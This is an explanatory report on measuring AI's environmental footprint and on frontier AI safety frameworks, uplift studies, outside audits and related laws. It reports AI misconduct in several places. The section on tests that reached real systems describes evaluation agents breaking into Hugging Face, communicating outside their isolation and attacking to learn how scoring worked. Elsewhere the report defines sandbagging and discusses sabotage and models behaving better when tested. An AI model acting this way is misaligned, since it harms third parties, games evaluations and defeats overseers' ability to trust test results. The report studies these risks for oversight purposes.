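Companies still lack a common method for measuring AI's footprint. Watershed, which sells carbon-accounting software, proposed in July 2026 that they report kilograms of CO₂e per million tokens, including emissions from training and hardware. Tokens are a better unit than prompts for measuring agents, but the energy used per token varies. About 96% of Hausfather's tokens were text that the agent had already processed and was rereading, which he assumes takes a tenth of the energy of processing new text. Applying a single rate to every token could therefore overstate an agent's footprint several times over.

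The International Telecommunication Union is working on a standard for AI's environmental impact, according to its *AI Standards for Global Impact*. The French communications regulator, Arcep (2025), wants the largest providers to publish figures based on a common method and suggests drawing on the French "Frugal AI" guidelines that Mistral followed.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's "known or estimated energy consumption". According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Energy and resource efficiency*, developers who don't know the figure can estimate it from the computing resources used. The Green Software Foundation points out that this information goes to regulators, not the public. It adds that the Act doesn't require carbon figures or a standard method, and doesn't cover hardware manufacture.

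Lawyers have also disagreed about whether the duty covers only training or also everyday use. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) found a gap and proposed reading the Act to include everyday use. On the standard form in the voluntary code of practice published by the European Commission (2025), companies report the energy used in training, but only the amount of computation for everyday use. The computation figure excludes the energy used by host machines, idle capacity and cooling, which made up 42% of the total in Google's study.

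The Commission is now working on a fuller method. From April to 15 May 2026 it consulted developers for a study that could lead to an energy label for AI, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). It also proposed an energy rating for data centres, as The Brussels Times' *EU unveils energy rating scheme for data centres amid rise in emissions* (2026) reports. The two would measure different things, since an efficient data centre can run an inefficient model. From 2027, revised EU reporting standards will also ask companies to report, where applicable, the emissions from cloud and data-centre services they buy, which gives these companies a reason to demand figures from their suppliers.

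In the US, a bill introduced in March 2026 would require data centres to report their environmental impact, and California already requires large companies to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions, according to *Vals Environmental Impacts Report* (Fowler, Almatov and Fein, 2026). A company-wide total would include the training and agent use that Google's per-prompt figure leaves out, but it wouldn't help a customer choose between two models.

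## Frontier AI companies: repeated capability tests and outside review

The harms that most worry frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, have mostly not happened yet. Terrorists building biological weapons with a chatbot's help is one example. Because the companies can't track such harms by comparing yearly totals, they test models for dangerous abilities before release, test again as models improve, and sometimes let outsiders check their conclusions.

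### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on catastrophic risks from its models. Most frameworks follow a similar sequence:

1. The company names a dangerous capability, such as enabling someone with basic scientific training to make a known biological weapon.
2. It sets a threshold, the level of that capability at which its existing safeguards would no longer be enough.
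3. It tests new models, often with cheap automated tests first and then with slower, more realistic ones if the results come close to the threshold.
4. If a model reaches the threshold, the company strengthens its safeguards before going further.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends pairing a measure of how dangerous a model is with a measure of how well its safeguards work. For example, a company might decide that if a model answers 60% of a set of expert questions about growing viruses, its filters must stop at least 995 of every 1,000 attempts to obtain such answers. If the filters stop only 970, the company should pause until they improve.

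A high score on a dangerous-capability test is a warning sign, so a company that wants to release a model quickly would prefer it to fail a test of weapons knowledge, whereas the developer of a sepsis alarm wants it to do well in tests. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, because the testers gave it poor instructions and tools, or because it deliberately underperformed, which specialists call sandbagging. A low score is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the testers can show that they tried hard to get a high one.

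### Three companies' frameworks

The table compares one dated version of each company's framework. Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic's next version took effect in July 2026.

| | Anthropic (February 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompts new tests | A significantly more capable model | A new frontier model, a large jump in an agent's abilities, or a significant change in how people can use a model | Regular testing, with alert levels set below the dangerous level |
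| Risk reports | Every three to six months | With major releases | No fixed interval |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |
| Outside review | Required in some circumstances | When the company thinks a release warrants it and evaluators are available | At the company's discretion |

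Anthropic's fixed interval makes it easier to notice a missing report. But in all three companies, the people who decide whether a model is safe enough to release are also responsible for the company's commercial success, and none of the frameworks lets an outsider veto their decision.

In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic committed to stop training or releasing more capable models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. In February 2026 the company dropped that unilateral commitment. It argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

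Whether the argument is right depends largely on how far behind rivals are. If they are two months behind, a six-month pause gives them the lead and delays dangerous models by only two months. If they are two years behind, the company keeps most of its lead and gains six months for safety work. A pause might also persuade rivals or governments to act, but this isn't guaranteed. The drawback of the change is easier to see, because without a pause attached to the threshold, outsiders know little about what the company will do after a bad result except that it will reconsider.

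### Scores for twelve frameworks

In December 2025, before Anthropic's change, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies. SaferAI is a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. The team used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they recorded a score, the reasons for it and quotations from the framework.

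Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best-scoring practice on each criterion would score 54%, which the researchers call the "peer ceiling".

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment, such as safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
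| Analysis, such as risk tolerance and thresholds | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow from older industries. Most companies could, for instance, appoint a senior risk officer without any new science, but the median score for having one was zero. Analysis has the lowest ceiling, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

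Stelling and colleagues also found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" used for important actions, including pausing. Several companies judged their risk relative to competitors' models. If each company may relax its standards when another does, standards can fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

The researchers scored written commitments, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company controls 18% of its risks. A company whose staff ignore an excellent policy could outscore a careful company with a vague one. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present more than whether it was good, so a company could raise its score by adding paragraphs to its policy. The scoring also involves judgment, and the researchers measured companies against an ideal from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who is also on this team. The individual findings,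 such as the missing risk officers, are therefore more useful than the totals.

### Uplift studies: people with and without AI help

Many thresholds concern what a person could do with a model's help, and testing the model alone isn't enough to determine that. A model may do very well on a virology exam but be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience. A human uplift study measures whether AI makes people meaningfully better at a task than they would be under a "status quo", such as having only the internet. This roughly follows the definition in NAAIMES (2026), a document from an international network of government AI-testing bodies.

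Researchers typically recruit volunteers and assign them at random to work with or without the model. When the concern is a weapon, the volunteers do a harmless task that needs similar skills. Suppose 10 of 100 people finish the task using only the internet, and 18 of another 100 finish using both the internet and the model. The uplift is 8 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 18 points, so the model may have helped a great deal or not at all. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, the researchers would need about 290 people in each group, and laboratory time for all of them.

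The answer also depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. In the next table, the group with the new model performs the same each time.

| Comparison group | Share who finish | Share who finish with the new model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No internet or AI | 4% | 18% | 14 points |
| Internet only | 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| Internet and last year's model | 16% | 18% | 2 points |

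The bottom row is the right baseline for judging how much one release adds to the existing danger, but a poor one for judging whether the danger is acceptable. A company with a threshold of 5 points could release a model every year that raises novices' success by 4 points over its predecessor. No release would cross the threshold, yet after five years novices' success would have risen by 20 points. Companies should therefore measure every model against one fixed baseline, preferably the internet without AI, and also report the change since the last model.

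That fixed baseline is becoming difficult to maintain. Search engines now answer with AI, volunteers in the comparison group may secretly use a chatbot, and people who are used to AI may work unusually badly without it. Volunteers also differ in how well they use a model, so a study of beginners who type one vague question and give up is weak evidence of what a determined person could do with months to practise.

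Researchers still need the comparison group, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published a trial in 2025 in which 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. The AI tools in the trial are now old, but the result is still a good reason not to replace measurement with a survey.

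NIST is preparing guidance on how to run such studies. It released a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, on 24 November 2026 and will take comments until 22 February.

### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

METR uses people as a baseline in another way, by timing skilled humans on a set of tasks, most of them in software. A model's time horizon is how long these people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on its new, harder tasks.

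At that pace, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year and threefold in six months. A yearly test, like the one US bank regulators used to ask for, would be almost useless. Even a company that tests every six months needs to set its alert level at a third of the dangerous level, or a model could go from safe to dangerous between two tests.

The same growth makes the tests less useful. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon early in the year at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model succeeded at most of the tasks, METR had few very long ones left, and for many of those it had only guessed how long a human would need. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that range spans 13 months of progress, so the test could hardly distinguish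 the model from one a year more advanced.

Longer tasks help but are expensive. To time three people on each of 50 tasks that take 27 hours, METR would have to pay for 4,050 hours of skilled work, about two years for one person. If models' horizons grow tenfold again, the equivalent set would take 20 years of work. Kinniment and colleagues also find that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. Once that happens, evaluators can tell from the human baseline that a model is ahead but have little idea how far.

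Computers can score many software tasks automatically by running the code, but they can't score a research plan this way. Experts have to read each answer and may disagree, which makes scoring slower, more expensive and less reliable. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless see improvement on tasks that are hard to score. A company that used only automatically scored tests would measure its models' coding ability precisely but learn little about their judgment, which matters just as much if the models are to do research by themselves.

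### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

When tests can no longer show that a model is incapable of something, the company has to use other evidence to argue that the model won't do it. Outside reviewers then have to assess that argument instead of a test score. METR has reviewed such arguments for Anthropic several times.

The earliest case concerned sabotage, in which a model acts on its own against the people relying on it, for example by hiding flaws in code or distorting research. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing substantially to a catastrophe through sabotage. Two other Anthropic researchers reviewed the report, as did METR, an outside organisation.

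For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, along with other materials. METR had more access than in any of its earlier evaluations. With both drafts, it could check whether the public version left out anything that would change a reader's mind. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk.

In 2026 the two organisations repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed a version of the sabotage report dated 11 February and a revised version it received on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report mostly presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have improved some parts. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It wanted deeper checks on whether the model behaves better when it recognises that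 it is being tested, because if it does, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. METR published both reviews with an account of how they differed, and undertook to update them if Anthropic's final public text changed in ways that affected its opinion. This is a sensible precaution, because later edits to the report could make a favourable review misleading.

This kind of review tests whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. Because the company wrote the report, the review can't establish that the company provided all the relevant evidence or that every experiment ran as described, even if reviewers see the unredacted version.

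METR's latest review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence, so readers can tell which conclusions they have to take on trust.

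*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the main estimate, which is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase.

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a model meets it when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks the company has already crossed it.

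The measurement is too imprecise to show who is right. The threshold is 2, the estimate is about 2, and the range extends well to either side, so the chance that the true figure exceeds the threshold is roughly even. The baselines may also differ. If AI had already sped up research by 10% during METR's comparison period, twice that pace would be 2.2 times the unaided one. A framework could deal with such cases by stating in advance what the company will do when the range includes the threshold. The cautious rule would be to act as soon as the upper end of the range crosses the threshold, which here would have happened while the estimate was still well below 2.

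### A proposal for auditing frontier AI companies

METR can review only what a company agrees to show it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. When companies do share internal information, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The companies can influence the timing and scope of these assessments and what the assessor publishes.

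Under the proposal, auditors would check companies' safety claims and judge their practices against their own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its security against theft, and how managers make safety decisions. Such an audit would be broader than a test of one model and closer to ISO/IEC 42001 certification, except that auditors would also check whether the safeguards work.

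Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support:

- **Level 1** corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly speak about particular systems. The researchers recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- **Level 2** gives auditors more non-public information and a view of risks across the company, so they depend less on its statements. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
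- **Levels 3 and 4** leave progressively less to trust. At the top level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

Auditors could examine a model's internal workings, its training records and the company's allocation of computing power, and could interview staff. To protect secrets, a few auditors might read the most sensitive files on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An audit report would list the assumptions behind its conclusions. Those conclusions would expire, and a new release or a serious incident would trigger another review.

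Independence is harder to arrange, and New York's hiring-tool law shows what can happen when the organisation being audited chooses and pays its auditor. The proposal calls for auditors to disclose financial ties, for standard contracts that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and for a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a company. It also calls for research into other ways to pay auditors, such as a levy on all developers that would fund auditors assigned by a separate body.

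Auditors of frontier AI have no accreditation system, no disciplinary body, and no settled legal protection when they act in good faith. The researchers want something like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the US, and suggest that governments could create demand for audits by requiring them from suppliers. Several of the researchers work for organisations that assess AI companies and would presumably gain from that demand. This is a reason to let others write the accreditation rules, though it doesn't weaken the case for checking companies' claims.

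Brundage and colleagues respond to the objection that audits would slow companies down and expose their secrets by noting that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. The comparison is fair for access but weaker for standards, because financial auditors have had generations to agree on what sound accounts look like, and there is no such agreement yet for arguments about sabotage.

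### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, a capability test itself caused harm when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

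Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale. It disclosed three break-ins in July and had added a fourth incident by September. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly, discounting evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

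These incidents affect the test results as well as the victims. An agent that finds out how a test is scored may get a high mark without having the skill being tested, which undermines the test's construct validity. Telling a model that everything is a simulation also makes the test a poor guide to how the model treats systems it believes are real, and is dangerous if that is false.

In October, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test such agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The advice on test design includes these points:

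- give agents access only to what the task requires, and state the limits of the task clearly;
- limit communication between agents to intended channels, and use infrastructure that is discarded after one test where possible;
- allow connections only to listed addresses, through a gateway that someone monitors;
- assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup;
- test the containment itself before relying on it, and build a way to stop agents quickly.

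The agencies also want companies to define near misses and score incidents by severity. A company that counted only successful break-ins would overlook tests in which an agent tried to break in and failed. The definition of a control incident excludes cases in which an outsider hijacks the agent, so a company needs to record those separately.

Under tighter isolation, an agent that can't reach the internet may show less of what it could do in real use. Testers can recover some realism by building copies of websites and company networks inside the closed environment. For the most dangerous abilities, they will probably have to accept a less realistic test and set a lower threshold to allow for what the test may miss.

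### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers also learn from a company's staff, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about how freely staff can talk. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reports both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

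OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was the manner of doing so. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

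Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right, because a company could cite the same policies whether it wanted to protect legitimate secrets or silence critics. Either way, employees who are unsure what they may tell an assessor will tell it less, and the assessor won't know what it has missed. Companies could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in writing with the assessor, before a review begins, which subjects staff may discuss and through which channels. The agreement should also allow staff to speak to the assessor without their managers present.

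### Legal duties in the EU, California and New York

Laws now make some of these voluntary practices mandatory. The EU's AI Act applies special rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Their developers can show compliance by following a code of practice. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027.

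| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developers must evaluate models, including by deliberately attacking them | Large developers must publish a framework and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model | Similar to California |
| Outside assessment | Under the code, independent evaluators must test the model, with exceptions | Developers must disclose any role that outside evaluators played, but needn't use any | No compulsory outside audit |
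| Reporting a serious incident | Within 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Normally within 15 days | Within 72 hours |

The EU comes closest to requiring an outside check. A developer that follows the code can skip the check if its model is similar to another that has already proved safe enough, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a great deal while qualified evaluators are scarce, and it gives companies little reason to help train more.

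California relies on companies' own promises. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Enforcing these promises rewards vague drafting, because a company that promises to test every three months breaks the law if it misses a test, while one that promises to test "as appropriate" can hardly break it. A legal minimum for a few items, such as the interval between tests and the content of a risk report, would remove that advantage.

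### The unpublished White House framework

The US federal government has a voluntary arrangement for testing frontier models, but most of it is secret. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, set up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Models that reach a classified threshold become "covered frontier models". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the government then asks the developers for access for up to 30 days before they release these models to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

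The administration finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the records. The government released 132 pages that revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The government later declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the non-profit, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

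The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which have cleared staff and don't depend on developers' money, assess the models before the government decides. It also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

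The US government has good reasons to keep its test questions secret. Publishing them would make the test less useful and show foreign governments which attacks worry the US most. But the government could still publish how often it tests a model, who can challenge a result, and what happens when a developer refuses to take part, because none of this would reveal the questions.
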